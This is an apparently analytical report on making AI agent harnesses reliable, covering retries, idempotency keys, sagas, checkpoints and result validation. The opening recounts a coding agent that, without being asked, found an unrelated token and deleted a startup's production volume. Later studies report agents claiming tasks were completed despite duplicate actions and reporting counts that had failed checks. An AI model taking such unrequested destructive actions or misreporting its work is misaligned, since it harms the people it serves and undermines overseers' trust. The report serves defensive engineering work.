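In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane, the founder, identifies the agent as Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging environment, the copy of a system that developers use for testing, the agent ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent a single deletion request. Railway's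 interface for programs required no confirmation. The volume held production data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent used an AWS key, but both companies describe a Railway token. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes a long-lived token, found on a developer's machine, that gave access to the whole account.

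Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious. A token restricted to staging would have prevented this deletion. But as Abdelwahab describes them, most of the narrower tokens limit where a program can act, not what it can do there. A token for managing the production site's domains might still have been able to delete the production volume, which is why Crane also asks for limits by type of operation.

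When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected. A model's later account of its own behavior is weak evidence of what caused it, though this one fits the facts. The agent also listed rules in its instructions against destructive actions, but those rules were only text in its context, and nothing enforced them. The division between staging and production gave little protection because the agent could read a file containing a credential that worked for both.

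The backups weren't effectively partitioned either. Crane reported that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, and that PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old copy. People arrived to collect cars from PocketOS's customers, who had no record of the bookings. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion also covered the backups and made them look unavailable, but Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. On April 27, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete. The off-site copy worked as a bulkhead, but for several days PocketOS didn't know whether it could be used.

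Railway already gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested by a program took effect at once. The support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) records that another customer had lost a volume this way on April 13. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs and delayed the deletion of backups too.

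A budget or an ordinary circuit breaker would not have helped PocketOS, because a single call did all the damage, and that call succeeded and used few resources. Delaying the deletion would have helped even if the agent had behaved the same way. The drawbacks of a delay are modest. Railway has to store deleted data for two more days, and customers who want data gone immediately have to wait.

Another widely reported case is much weaker evidence about agents. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* repeated a Swedish newspaper's report that an agent with access to a production company's server had erased the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. Gil (2026) notes in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated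 and blamed human error. Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4 found no AI was involved. In all these accounts, the backup failed and the raw footage survived, so the editors had to start again and the premiere moved to 2027. A working backup would have saved the edit whether a person or an agent deleted it.

### One misreading in every compartment

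Partitions stop a fault from spreading, but the same fault can still arise in several places. If 20 subagents each handle 20 of the disputed orders, none can corrupt another's context, but they all read the same refund policy with the same model. If the wording leads that model to the wrong start date for the 30 days, all 20 may make the same mistake, much as the duplicate computers on the first Ariane 5 rocket did.

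Suppose each subagent has a 10 percent chance of misreading the policy. If their errors are independent, the shop should expect two bad batches out of 20 and will almost never see all 20 go wrong. If they always read the policy the same way, there is a 10 percent chance that every batch is wrong. The average is two bad batches in both cases, but the bulkheads limit the worst case only when the errors are independent.

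Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often two agents running the same model fail together. In 18,000 trials, one agent handed work to another, and ordinary code checked whether each had followed its contract. When both agents ran Mistral Small 24B, both failed in 90.0 percent of the trials in which at least one did. With that overlap, if each agent failed 10 percent of the time, both would fail in about 9.5 percent of trials, compared with 1 percent if their failures were independent. Using the second agent to check the first would then reduce undetected failures only from 10 to about 9.5 percent.

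Some of this overlap may arise because the first agent's work affects the second. But the overlap fell when the researchers gave one agent a different model, so sharing a model contributes to it. Using a model from another company did not reduce the overlap further. The 90 percent figure comes from a single small model and may not apply to larger ones.

### How different are different models?

The usual remedy for shared faults is N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program independently and a vote decides each output. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested it with 27 programmers and found that their programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language. Of the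 resulting programs, 48 passed a first test and then ran on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

Voting still helped a good deal. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. About 68 percent of all possible groups of three had no failures. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, and the refund policy has the same weakness. Having three models vote on each order would probably correct occasional slips, but all three could use the wrong start date.

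Other studies also find that mixing models improves reliability less than hoped. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites work by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as would be expected if the models failed independently. The gain depended mostly on which models they combined. According to *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), if one shared cause accounts for all of the strongest agent's failures, a majority vote among agents can never be more reliable than that agent alone.

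Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions from more than 350 models across several datasets. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement could come from errors in the answer key, since good models will also agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong. The result is still a reason not to assume that two of the best models make different mistakes.

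*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a much higher average correlation, 0.77, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in forecasts on 568 yes-or-no questions. This figure deserves less weight because the paper defines error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Every forecast is too low if the event happens and too high if it doesn't, so even unrelated forecasts have correlated errors. If two people picked probabilities at random for events that happen half the time, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75.

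Models that reason differently can still fail together if they rely on the same evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) places such models in a single "epistemic fault domain", regardless of who made them. If the shop's database returns a partial list, three models from three companies will all miss the same orders. A second opinion is therefore more useful if it draws on a different source, such as the payment provider's list of disputes.

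The shop can also stagger the batches. If one subagent processes the first 20 orders and a person checks its decisions against the policy before the other subagents start, a misreading affects one batch instead of 20. This delays the remaining refunds, and it works only if the first batch includes the kind of order the model gets wrong, in this case a parcel that arrived late.

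## What happens to actions already taken when a step is retried or undone?

When a refund call times out, the harness can't determine whether the provider has paid the customer, never received the request, or still has it queued. Under at-least-once execution, the harness repeats the call until it gets a confirmation, so every customer gets paid but some may get paid twice. Under at-most-once execution, it never repeats a call, so nobody gets paid twice but some customers may get nothing. If four refund calls time out and two of them went through, the first rule pays two customers twice and the second leaves two unpaid. The shop wants each refund to take effect exactly once, which usually requires some help from the provider.

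### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent, but paying out $40 is not. Attaching an idempotency key to a payment request makes it safe to repeat. *Idempotent requests*, in the documentation of the payment company Stripe, explains that the server saves its first response for each key and returns that response whenever the key arrives again. If the repeated request has different parameters, the server returns an error. Stripe may delete a key once it is 24 hours old, and reusing a deleted key can start a new payment.

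The protection depends on where the key comes from. In one setup that Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) test in *UndoBench*, the harness computes the key from the task, the tool's name and the call's arguments. This key changes whenever the model rewords the request, and it can be the same for two separate actions. If a customer is owed two $20 refunds for two broken mugs, the two calls may be identical, in which case the provider treats the second as a repeat and the customer is $20 short. Sah and colleagues state that their method assumes identical calls within one task represent the same action.

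Letting the model choose the key is also risky, because it may change the key when it retries, for example by adding "-retry1". It is better to derive the key from the intended action. Stripe suggests using something like a shopping cart's ID. In the refund run, the harness could assign the key "dispute 217, refund 1" when the agent decides on the refund, and keep it however the model words later requests. The harness should also store the full request, since Stripe rejects a reworded request that carries an old key.

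### A safe sequence for one refund

With a key for each intended action, the harness can handle the timeout as follows:

1. Write the key and the full request to a log that survives a crash.
2. Send the request, with the dispute number attached so that the refund can be found later.
3. If a confirmation arrives, add it to the log.
4. If the call times out, look for the refund at the provider. If it is there, log it and continue.
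5. If it isn't there, send the stored request again with the same key.
6. If the outcome is still unknown after 24 hours, stop retrying and pass the case to a person.

The harness has to write the log entry before it sends the request. If it sent the request first and crashed before logging it, its records would not show that money might have moved. If it crashes after writing the entry but before sending the request, the restarted harness finds an entry without an outcome and treats it like a timeout.

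Stripe's *Advanced error handling* recommends much the same procedure, except that after a timeout it allows a retry with the same idempotency key without first checking whether the payment went through. Checking matters more after a server error (status code 500), because the provider may have moved the money before the error occurred. Stripe saves the error, so retrying with the same key returns it again, but retrying with a new one could pay twice. After the 24-hour window, Stripe advises against retrying with either key until someone has found out what happened.

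### Why looking first is not enough

Many services don't accept keys, so an agent can only check whether a call has already taken effect before repeating it. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how well this works in 25,930 runs with nine models. The sandbox had six simulated services, including billing, mail and software deployment, and twelve types of fault. A ledger recorded everything the services did, so Li could count duplicates without relying on the agent's report. The table gives the share of runs with a duplicate for eight of the models.

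| What happened to the request | Six stronger models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out, but the reply never arrived | 0.5% | 18% |
| Carried out, but the server returned an error | 8% | 47% |
| Still in progress, carried out 90 seconds later | 56% | about 70% |
| Delivered twice by the network | 74% | 75% |

The stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, nearly always checked whether a call had already taken effect before repeating it. This solves the first case, where the finished action is already visible. It fails in the third case, because the agent finds nothing and sends a second request while the first is still pending. In the fourth case, the agent sees an ordinary success message and has no reason to check.

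Li proves that an agent cannot solve the third case by checking, however often it checks, unless it knows how long a request can stay in progress. Suppose that in one situation the provider will never carry out the refund request, and in another it will do so after a delay *δ*. In both, the agent sees a timeout, then a list of payments without the refund. To complete the task in the first situation, the agent has to send the refund request again, say within a time *T*. If the list takes a time *λ* to update and *δ* is longer than *T* + *λ*, the two situations look the same to the agent throughout that time. It therefore sends the request again in the second situation too, and the customer gets two refunds. If both requests carry the same key, however, the provider pays only once.

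Without a key, the harness can wait out the longest possible delay before checking whether the action went through. When the delay was always 90 seconds, a two-minute wait produced the right result in 99 percent of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait was right in only 84 percent of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. When the harness attached keys, 94 percent of runs produced the right result, and the average run took a minute and a half. Waiting is therefore a good substitute for keys only where the provider guarantees a short limit on the delay.

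An incomplete list of past actions can be worse than no list. Agents duplicated about 30 percent of actions when they could check an incomplete list, but only 13 percent when they had no list, because they then usually asked a human operator. The simulated operator always knew which actions had been taken and answered within 15 minutes, which few companies could match.

When Li changed the services so that every action accepted a key, agents attached one in 98 percent of runs with a fault, and the duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. When a request was delayed and the agent repeated it with the original key, no duplicate occurred. The remaining duplicates occurred because agents sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry. A harness that assigns keys itself would prevent both errors.

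The tasks in this study explicitly asked agents to perform every action exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12 to 22 percent in cases where the agent could check whether the action had already happened, so agents with ordinary instructions may be less careful than the table suggests. In 90 percent of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

### Retries by the harness

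A harness that automatically retries failed calls can bypass the model's caution. When Li added ordinary automatic retries without idempotency keys, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72 to 50 percent, because the harness resent the request before the model learned of the timeout.

Sah and colleagues found a similar problem by running each task twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with a fault. This let them separate agents that couldn't do the task from agents that couldn't recover. Without a fault, two small Llama models completed 83.5 percent of tasks. When a service carried out an action but its reply didn't arrive, they recovered in only 46.7 percent of the cases they could otherwise complete, averaged across three recovery methods. With the simplest method, repeating a failed call up to three times, 53 percent of runs produced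 a duplicate.

Two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better with simple retries, recovering in 21.5 percent of cases. Adding keys raised this only to 33.2 percent, because only three of the twelve services in the test supported them. When all twelve did, the rate reached 97.2 percent and there were no duplicates. Developers should therefore test whether a service supports keys, since sending them has no effect if the server ignores them.

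In a further test, the harness checked whether the action had already been completed before retrying. Seven of the tasks offered no way to check, so the harness never repeated the call. It succeeded on these tasks every time because the first call had always gone through in this test. If the first call had failed, this at-most-once rule would have left the work undone.

### What a checkpoint leaves out

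Durable execution records the result of every step as it finishes, instead of saving only occasional checkpoints. After a crash, the program starts again, but the system supplies the recorded results of completed steps instead of repeating them. If the refund run crashes at order 217, it can use the stored results for the first 216 orders and continue from there.

A step can run twice if the harness crashes after an action is taken but before it is recorded. If the provider pays the refund for order 217 and the harness crashes before logging the result, the log shows an unfinished step and the system runs it again. Conventional programs prevent a second refund with an idempotency key, a reference number that lets the server recognize a repeated request. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can fail for a restarted agent, because the model may give the request a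 different reference number, and the server then accepts it as a new transaction.

In a test with Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank, the agent sent the money twice in all ten runs that were restored to a checkpoint from before the transfer, and in none of the ten runs without a restore. The experiment is small and uses one model, but the mechanism is general, because a restored agent no longer has a record of the transfer.

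A restored agent can also regain a permission it has already used. Suppose a manager approves one deletion, the agent carries it out, and the agent is then restored to a checkpoint from just after the approval. The approval now looks unused in the agent's context, so the service that accepts approvals has to keep its own record of which ones have been used.

Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated or stale actions in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, though some of these look like ordinary bugs unrelated to checkpoints. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

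A harness can record the model's tool call as a separate step before carrying it out, so that after a crash it can resend the stored request word for word. This doesn't help when someone deliberately returns to a checkpoint from before the call, because the model then has to write a new call.

In that case, the record of outside actions has to survive the restore. Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log outside the agent and using a second model to compare each new call with it. If the new call has the same purpose as a logged one, the agent gets the old result. If the call differs, for example in its recipient, the system blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the run. They have not yet built or evaluated this system, and the comparing model could make mistakes. For refunds, keys based on dispute numbers would give much of the same protection without a model. AgentRewind,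 the checkpoint system that did best in the tests of restarts, already replays outside calls from a log, as Li notes.

### Sagas

Keys protect a single call, but an action with several parts can stop partway through. Sah and colleagues interrupted four such tasks, and neither simple retries nor keys recovered the task in any of more than 600 runs. Checking first worked in about a quarter of runs, all from one task, in which the harness could detect that a new version of a service was already running and only had to switch traffic to it. In another task, the interrupted operation left a lock file that blocked the next attempt, and the harness had no way to clear it.

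The standard way to plan for half-finished work comes from databases. A database normally treats a transaction as a unit that happens completely or not at all, and it locks the data involved until the transaction ends. If a transaction takes hours, everyone else has to wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting it into smaller transactions *T*₁ to *Tₙ* and giving each one a compensating transaction, *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on, that undoes its effect. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes. Either all the steps succeed, or the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order:

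*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tⱼ*, *Cⱼ*, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

Compensation doesn't restore the old state. In an example from Garcia-Molina and Salem, a step reserves a seat on a flight. Its compensation has to subtract one from the current number of reservations rather than write back the earlier number, because other customers may have booked or cancelled since then. Other people may also have seen the intermediate state, such as a customer who found the flight full.

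Some steps have no acceptable compensation. The documentation project arc42, in its entry on the *saga pattern*, divides steps into compensatable ones, a pivot after which the saga must run forward, and retriable ones that the system repeats until they succeed. The refund could have four steps:

| Step | Type | If something goes wrong later |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the dispute as in progress | Compensatable | Remove the mark |
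| Reserve the amount in the refund budget | Compensatable | Release the reservation |
| Send the refund through the payment provider | Pivot | Continue to the next step |
| Record the refund and email the customer | Retriable | Repeat until it succeeds |

If the budget is empty, the harness removes the mark and the saga ends with nothing paid. Once the provider has paid, undoing the payment would mean charging the customer again, which the shop can't do without permission. The email comes last because nobody can unsend it, and it needs a key so that retries don't send duplicates.

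A timeout at the payment step is again the awkward case, because the harness has no record of whether the saga has passed the pivot. If it releases the budget but the refund went through, the shop's records will be wrong. The harness has to establish whether the refund went through before it continues the saga or undoes its earlier steps.

A compensating transaction can also fail, for instance because of a bug that recurs on every attempt. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest writing an alternative version of it or having a programmer repair it by hand. They call manual repair inelegant but practical, and it delays other transactions less than it would in a conventional transaction because the saga holds no locks while it waits.

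### Sagas for agents

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this method to teams of agents. In the paper's example, agents book a flight, a hotel, a train, a second hotel and a return flight, and each booking has a matching cancellation. If one booking fails, the system cancels the earlier ones and sends an error report to the planning agents, which revise the itinerary.

The system keeps the information needed for compensation outside the agents' contexts, since a model may have lost track of an early booking by the time it has to cancel it. It stores the bookings and a log of each operation's inputs, results and method of reversal. It also stores a graph of which operations depend on which, so that it can cancel only what the failure affects. Separate agents with short contexts check the results.

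Chang and Geng's experiments give little evidence about undoing real actions. They tested models from March 2025 on planning problems, where compensation meant cancelling parts of a schedule. In one problem, a family was coordinating a Thanksgiving dinner and a flight arrived three hours late. Claude 3.7's new plan left the oven unattended and moved dinner past its deadline, although the instructions ruled out both. This supports storing constraints outside the model. But a real cancellation can also time out, incur a fee or come too late, and the experiments didn't cover any of these.

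### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

Before the run starts, the developer can sort the agent's actions by what can be done about them afterwards. Sah and colleagues use three classes, and the refund run includes actions from each.

| Class | Meaning | Example | After a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The earlier state can return | An edit to the draft summary | Restore the earlier version |
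| Compensable | A second action offsets the first, but traces remain | Store credit that the customer hasn't spent | Withdraw the credit and keep both entries |
| Irreversible | Nothing removes the effect | An email to the customer | Send a correction |

The line between the last two depends on what counts as undoing an action. Garcia-Molina and Salem treat a second letter explaining the problem as compensation for the first, but doubt that anyone can undo firing a missile. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, since the customer was still charged twice. A harness should likewise keep the original action in its log after compensating for it, because the action still happened.

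These classes indicate how bad a duplicate would be, but not how likely one is. Two of the twelve tasks behind Sah and colleagues' main results involved irreversible messages. When a reply was lost, simple retries never duplicated the message in the task where the service recognised keys, but always did in the task where it didn't. The harness therefore has to take into account both an action's class and whether the service can recognise a repeat. Irreversible actions without a key are the most dangerous and are good candidates for human approval.

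Models can't be relied on to distinguish between reversible and irreversible actions on their own. In Li's tests, after an unclear fault, agents repeated irreversible actions without checking in 9.6 percent of runs and reversible ones in 6.3 percent. The difference could be due to chance, but agents did not appear to take more care when a mistake would be permanent.

An action's class can also change over time. Store credit is compensable until the customer spends it. A delay can make an irreversible action reversible for a while, as Railway's 48-hour delay does for deleted volumes. The shop could also hold its emails for an hour, so that the harness can withdraw a refund notice if the refund fails.

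## Should the model or the harness decide that a result cannot be trusted?

An agent system can retry a step, restart or run a compensating transaction only after it detects that something went wrong. Most agent software leaves that judgement to the model, which also chooses what to do next. Experiments from the second half of 2026 suggest dividing the work between the model and the harness. The harness should withhold a result that ordinary code can prove wrong, because models often report a number even after a warning that it failed a check. When the evidence is weaker and another tool could do the same job, warning the model and letting it choose can work well.

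### What agent software does by default

Many harnesses connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. According to MCP's *Errors*, the model reads a tool error as an ordinary result with a flag called isError. Protocol errors never reach the model. MCP's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal that is now final, treats invalid inputs as tool errors so that a model can read what was wrong with its call and correct it without human help.

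Agent frameworks add their own error handlers. The OpenAI Agents SDK, for example, turns a crash inside a tool into a message to the model. Developers can write their own message, or switch this off so that the error reaches their code.

LangChain, another framework, offers two error handlers with opposite defaults. The retry handler repeats a failed call twice, waiting longer each time. If the call still fails, the handler gives the error to the model by default, according to LangChain, but can be set to stop the run instead. The handler in *ToolErrorMiddleware* stops the run unless the developer has written a reply to the model for that kind of error. This also keeps internal details in error messages away from the model and the user.

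Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) has a plugin that gives the model guidance on what went wrong and allows three more attempts per tool. If the last attempt fails, the Python version raises the original error, while the Go version tells the model to stop using the tool, according to Google's *Reflect and Retry plugin for ADK*.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs the developer's own code, in the form of hooks, at fixed points in its loop. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists separate events for tool calls that succeed and tool calls that fail. A hook can also block a call before it runs or add text to the context next to the result.

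*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) surveyed these handlers in October 2026 and found no controlled evaluation of any of them. Most of the handlers give the error to the model as text and let it choose the next step. They also depend on an explicit error. If the refund agent's query returns 200 of 400 orders, no retry starts, and Claude Code treats the call as a success. By default, Google's plugin doesn't retry even when a tool reports a problem inside an otherwise successful result. Developers can add checks to the plugin or to a hook, but without them the model alone decides whether to trust the result.

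### Wrong answers from working services

Quiet faults are easy to trigger in real services. Dip and colleagues sent small, plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs, which programs use to query scientific databases. Ten ignored at least one misspelled filter name and returned a success status with the count for the whole collection, which was up to 691 times too large. Three ignored a filter whose value contained a typo, such as an impossible date. Six of the 14 that allowed the test returned fewer records than requested without an error. In all, 11 of the 15 had at least one such fault. The survey doesn't measure how often agents make these mistakes. Agents with correct documentation but no protection correctly answered 92.1 percent of questions put to nine of these APIs.

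An unfiltered count looks like any other count, so a check needs more information than the response contains. SilentGuard, the system that Dip and colleagues built, gets it by sending extra queries to the same service. It relies on the fact that every record either meets a condition or doesn't. If *N*(A and B) is the number of records that meet conditions A and B, then:

*N*(A and B) + *N*(A and not B) = *N*(A)

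Suppose 120 of the shop's 400 disputes involve a late parcel, and 30 of those 120 also involve a payment in euros. The agent queries the database for the number that involve both. A working database returns 30, and the harness's two extra queries return 90 late parcels not paid for in euros and 120 late parcels in total. The count passes because 30 + 90 = 120. If the database ignores the currency condition, all three queries return 120, and the count fails because 120 + 120 is 240, not 120.

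A single test can miss a fault. If the database ignores the condition about late parcels instead, it returns 100 for the agent's question, 300 for late parcels not paid for in euros and 400 for late parcels. The first two counts add up to the third, although the right answer to the agent's question is 30. The harness therefore repeats the test, negating each condition in turn. When it negates the late-parcel condition, all three queries return 100, so the first two counts no longer add up to the third and the harness detects the fault.

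SilentGuard has other exact checks. If the answer is a list, every record must meet the filter, no record may appear twice, and the length must match the reported total. If the service publishes its parameters, the harness rejects any call that uses an unlisted one. Of 84 documented operations in 13 public APIs, 61 allowed an exact check on the result, and all 84 allowed the check on parameter names.

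### Release, withhold or warn

For other operations, SilentGuard learns rules from fault-free responses, for example that a price is always positive. The examples may not include valid exceptions to a rule, so the harness estimates the rule's false-alarm rate as 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of fault-free examples that obeyed it. The estimate is zero for an exact check.

The harness releases a result that passes every check. If a result fails a check, the harness repeats the call once and uses the second response only if it passes every check. If the second response also fails, the harness withholds the result when the failed check has an estimated false-alarm rate of at most 1 percent. Otherwise, it leaves the result visible and adds a warning. No learned rule in the experiments had the 98 examples needed to qualify for withholding, so the harness withheld results when exact checks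 failed and added warnings when learned ones failed.

When the task is to count something, the harness also controls the final answer. It accepts only a number that has passed a check. After rejecting two answers, it replies that the count cannot be determined.

### Why a warning was not enough

The main test used the record-counting catalogue described earlier. The table shows the share of wrong answers when the catalogue had a fault. The first column is an average over seven models with published weights, and the others show results for OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models.

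| What the harness does when a count fails the check | Seven open models | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no check) | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warns the model | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warns the model and allows it to abstain | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| Withholds the count | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

Withholding the result worked for every model. Across the three GPT-5.6 models, it reduced wrong answers from 70.2 to 0.5 percent. The effect of a warning varied much more between models. Sol mostly heeded it, while Luna gave slightly more wrong answers with a warning than without one. Letting the open models answer "cannot be determined" helped considerably on average, but the share of runs with wrong answers still ranged from 0 to 59 percent, depending on the model.

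The warning generally affected the open models' answers. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free tasks to 0.43, and 40 percent of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. The 70.1 percent therefore includes some answers that gave readers a caveat. Dip and colleagues attribute the rest of the problem to a tendency to always give a number. Permission to abstain had a large effect when combined with a check, which fits this explanation, but almost no effect without one (73.3 percent wrong).

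Another comparison tested the effects of evidence and enforcement separately. A second model judged each result with or without the answers to the extra queries, and the harness treated its verdict either as advice or as a reason to block the result. Without the extra queries, about 71 percent of answers were wrong whether or not the harness could block results. With them, 71.2 percent were wrong when the verdict was only advice and 6.1 percent when the harness could block results. The judge needed evidence from outside the response, and the agent still reported the count in 77.4 percent of the runs that the judge had flagged.

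Hiding the failed count also matters. In one variant, the harness accepted only checked counts but left the failed count in the context. With open models, 0.5 to 24.8 percent of answers were wrong, depending on the model. This happened because agents kept trying other queries until one passed the check, even if it answered a different question.

### What withholding costs

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by giving no answer. When the catalogue had a fault, it reduced the open models' correct answers from 16.4 to 2.4 percent of runs, and 95.8 percent of runs ended without a number. The share of correct answers lost is smaller when most queries work. If a quarter of the queries had a fault, then at the measured rates, agents without a check would give about 68 right and 22 wrong answers per 100 tasks, while agents with SilentGuard would give about 64 right and 2 wrong. For refunds,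 a shop would probably accept losing about 4 right answers to avoid about 20 wrong ones. The tradeoff is less attractive in a task where a rough number is better than none.

The 1.7 percent also applies only to faults that the count check can detect. After fixing the design, Dip and colleagues wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell from 61.1 to 24.5 percent, but correct answers also fell, from 38.9 to 19.0 percent. One new fault skipped some records. The plain count was still right in 27 of 36 tasks, but the fault disrupted the extra queries, so the harness withheld all 36 answers.

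Exact checks also rest on assumptions about the data. An order with no recorded currency may match neither "paid in euros" nor "not paid in euros", so the sum is wrong even though the database works. New disputes arriving between two queries can have the same effect. The identity held in all 25 queries that Dip and colleagues sent to live services, but 25 queries are too few to estimate how often false alarms occur.

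The check on parameter names does better because it stops a bad call before it runs. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation with one wrong filter name and let them query nine real APIs. Wrong answers fell from 89.8 to 21.3 percent, and correct answers rose from 3.5 to 69.5 percent. The parameter check accounted for all of this gain. It turns a silent fault into an explicit error, which agents are much better at correcting. It can't inspect filters written inside a free-text search, where most of the remaining errors occurred.

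### Warnings that offer a way out

Panthi and Abdelfattah report gains from a system that never restricts the agent. Their Outcome Monitors learn rules from fault-free runs, for example that the order number in a response matches the one in the request, or that an order's status is one of a few known words. When a result breaks a rule, the harness leaves the result in place and attaches a receipt. The receipt names the broken rule and lists other tools that could do the job, but the agent is free to ignore it.

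In a test on 80 of the harder ToolMaze tasks with quiet faults, the share of tasks completed rose from 10.9 to 28.1 percent across four models when they were given receipts. A fifth model went from completing 5 of the 80 tasks to completing 20. After a receipt, agents switched to one of the listed tools 48.6 percent of the time and retried the same call 14 percent of the time.

Most of the receipt's benefit appears to come from the list of tools. When Panthi and Abdelfattah removed the list and left only the warning, agents did no better than they did without a receipt. Restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 points. A precise description of the broken rule made no detectable difference compared with a general warning, although the test could have missed an effect smaller than about 18 points.

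The receipts helped only where the fault was blocking the task. In a simulated retail shop, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 20 of 50 tasks with receipts and 6 without them when the fault was an impossible order status. When the fault was a total that didn't add up, it completed 35 of 50 with or without receipts. In another environment, where agents mostly finished despite the fault, they completed 25 of 32 tasks either way. A receipt can also do harm. In 114 pairs of fault-free runs, five tasks succeeded only with the monitor and five only without it.

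### Why the two studies disagree

The tasks explain most of the difference between these gains and the useless warnings in the catalogue test. Many ToolMaze faults, such as a negative price, break a rule that a program can learn from earlier responses, and the monitor detected 79.6 percent of the quiet faults in an audit. A wrong count breaks no such rule. When Dip and colleagues ran Outcome Monitors on the catalogue, the learned rules raised an alarm in 3.5 percent of runs with a fault and 6.2 percent of runs without one. Blocking the flagged results barely helped, and 70.9 percent of answers were still wrong.

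ToolMaze also usually gave agents an alternative when they distrusted a result. At least two recovery actions were available after 91.5 percent of receipts. In the catalogue test, an agent that distrusted a count could only try to work it out from other queries or admit that it had no answer, and the warning alone did not encourage it to admit that.

The scores also differ. ToolMaze counts completed tasks, so an agent that honestly gives up scores no better than one that reports a false result. SilentGuard would look harmful by that measure in the catalogue test, because it lowered the share of correct answers. In ToolMaze, 230 of the 320 runs with receipts still failed, and the completion rate doesn't show how many of those ended with a false statement to the user.

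Dip and colleagues also ran both systems on ToolMaze, and the results support this explanation. ToolMaze had no exact checks available, so SilentGuard could only warn. Under quiet faults, agents completed 23.2 percent of tasks with just a prompt to check their results, 30.5 percent with Outcome Monitors and 36.0 percent with SilentGuard. In a separate test, withholding results that failed a learned check led to a completion rate of 32.1 percent, compared with 33.5 percent for warning about them. The advantage of withholding therefore seems to depend on having proof that the result is wrong.

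### The same error in a different place

When the harness leaves a decision to the model, how it presents the error can change the outcome. Woo and colleagues tested this with 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. They used transient errors, where the right response was to repeat the call; fixable errors, which named a value to change; and permanent errors, where the agent should stop and tell the user.

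Harnesses normally leave the error in the tool result. In the first experiment, five of six models then retried the call after a transient error in at most 37 percent of cases. When the harness restated the same error in a note in the user's part of the conversation, those five models nearly always took the right step after transient and fixable errors. Adding one sentence of guidance, such as a statement that a retry should succeed, also helped most models. Four of the six did better when this guidance was in the note than when the same guidance was in the tool result.

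In this version, the harness deleted the failed call from the context and put the note in its place. This made Llama models keep calling tools after permanent errors. Llama 3.3 70B stopped correctly in 95 percent of cases with the ordinary tool result, but in only 2 percent with the note. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, even the sentence "Do not call any tool again" had no effect in 60 attempts. When the harness kept the failed call and added the note after it in a new user message, the 70B model stopped every time. Keeping the failed call made little difference on average for the other models.

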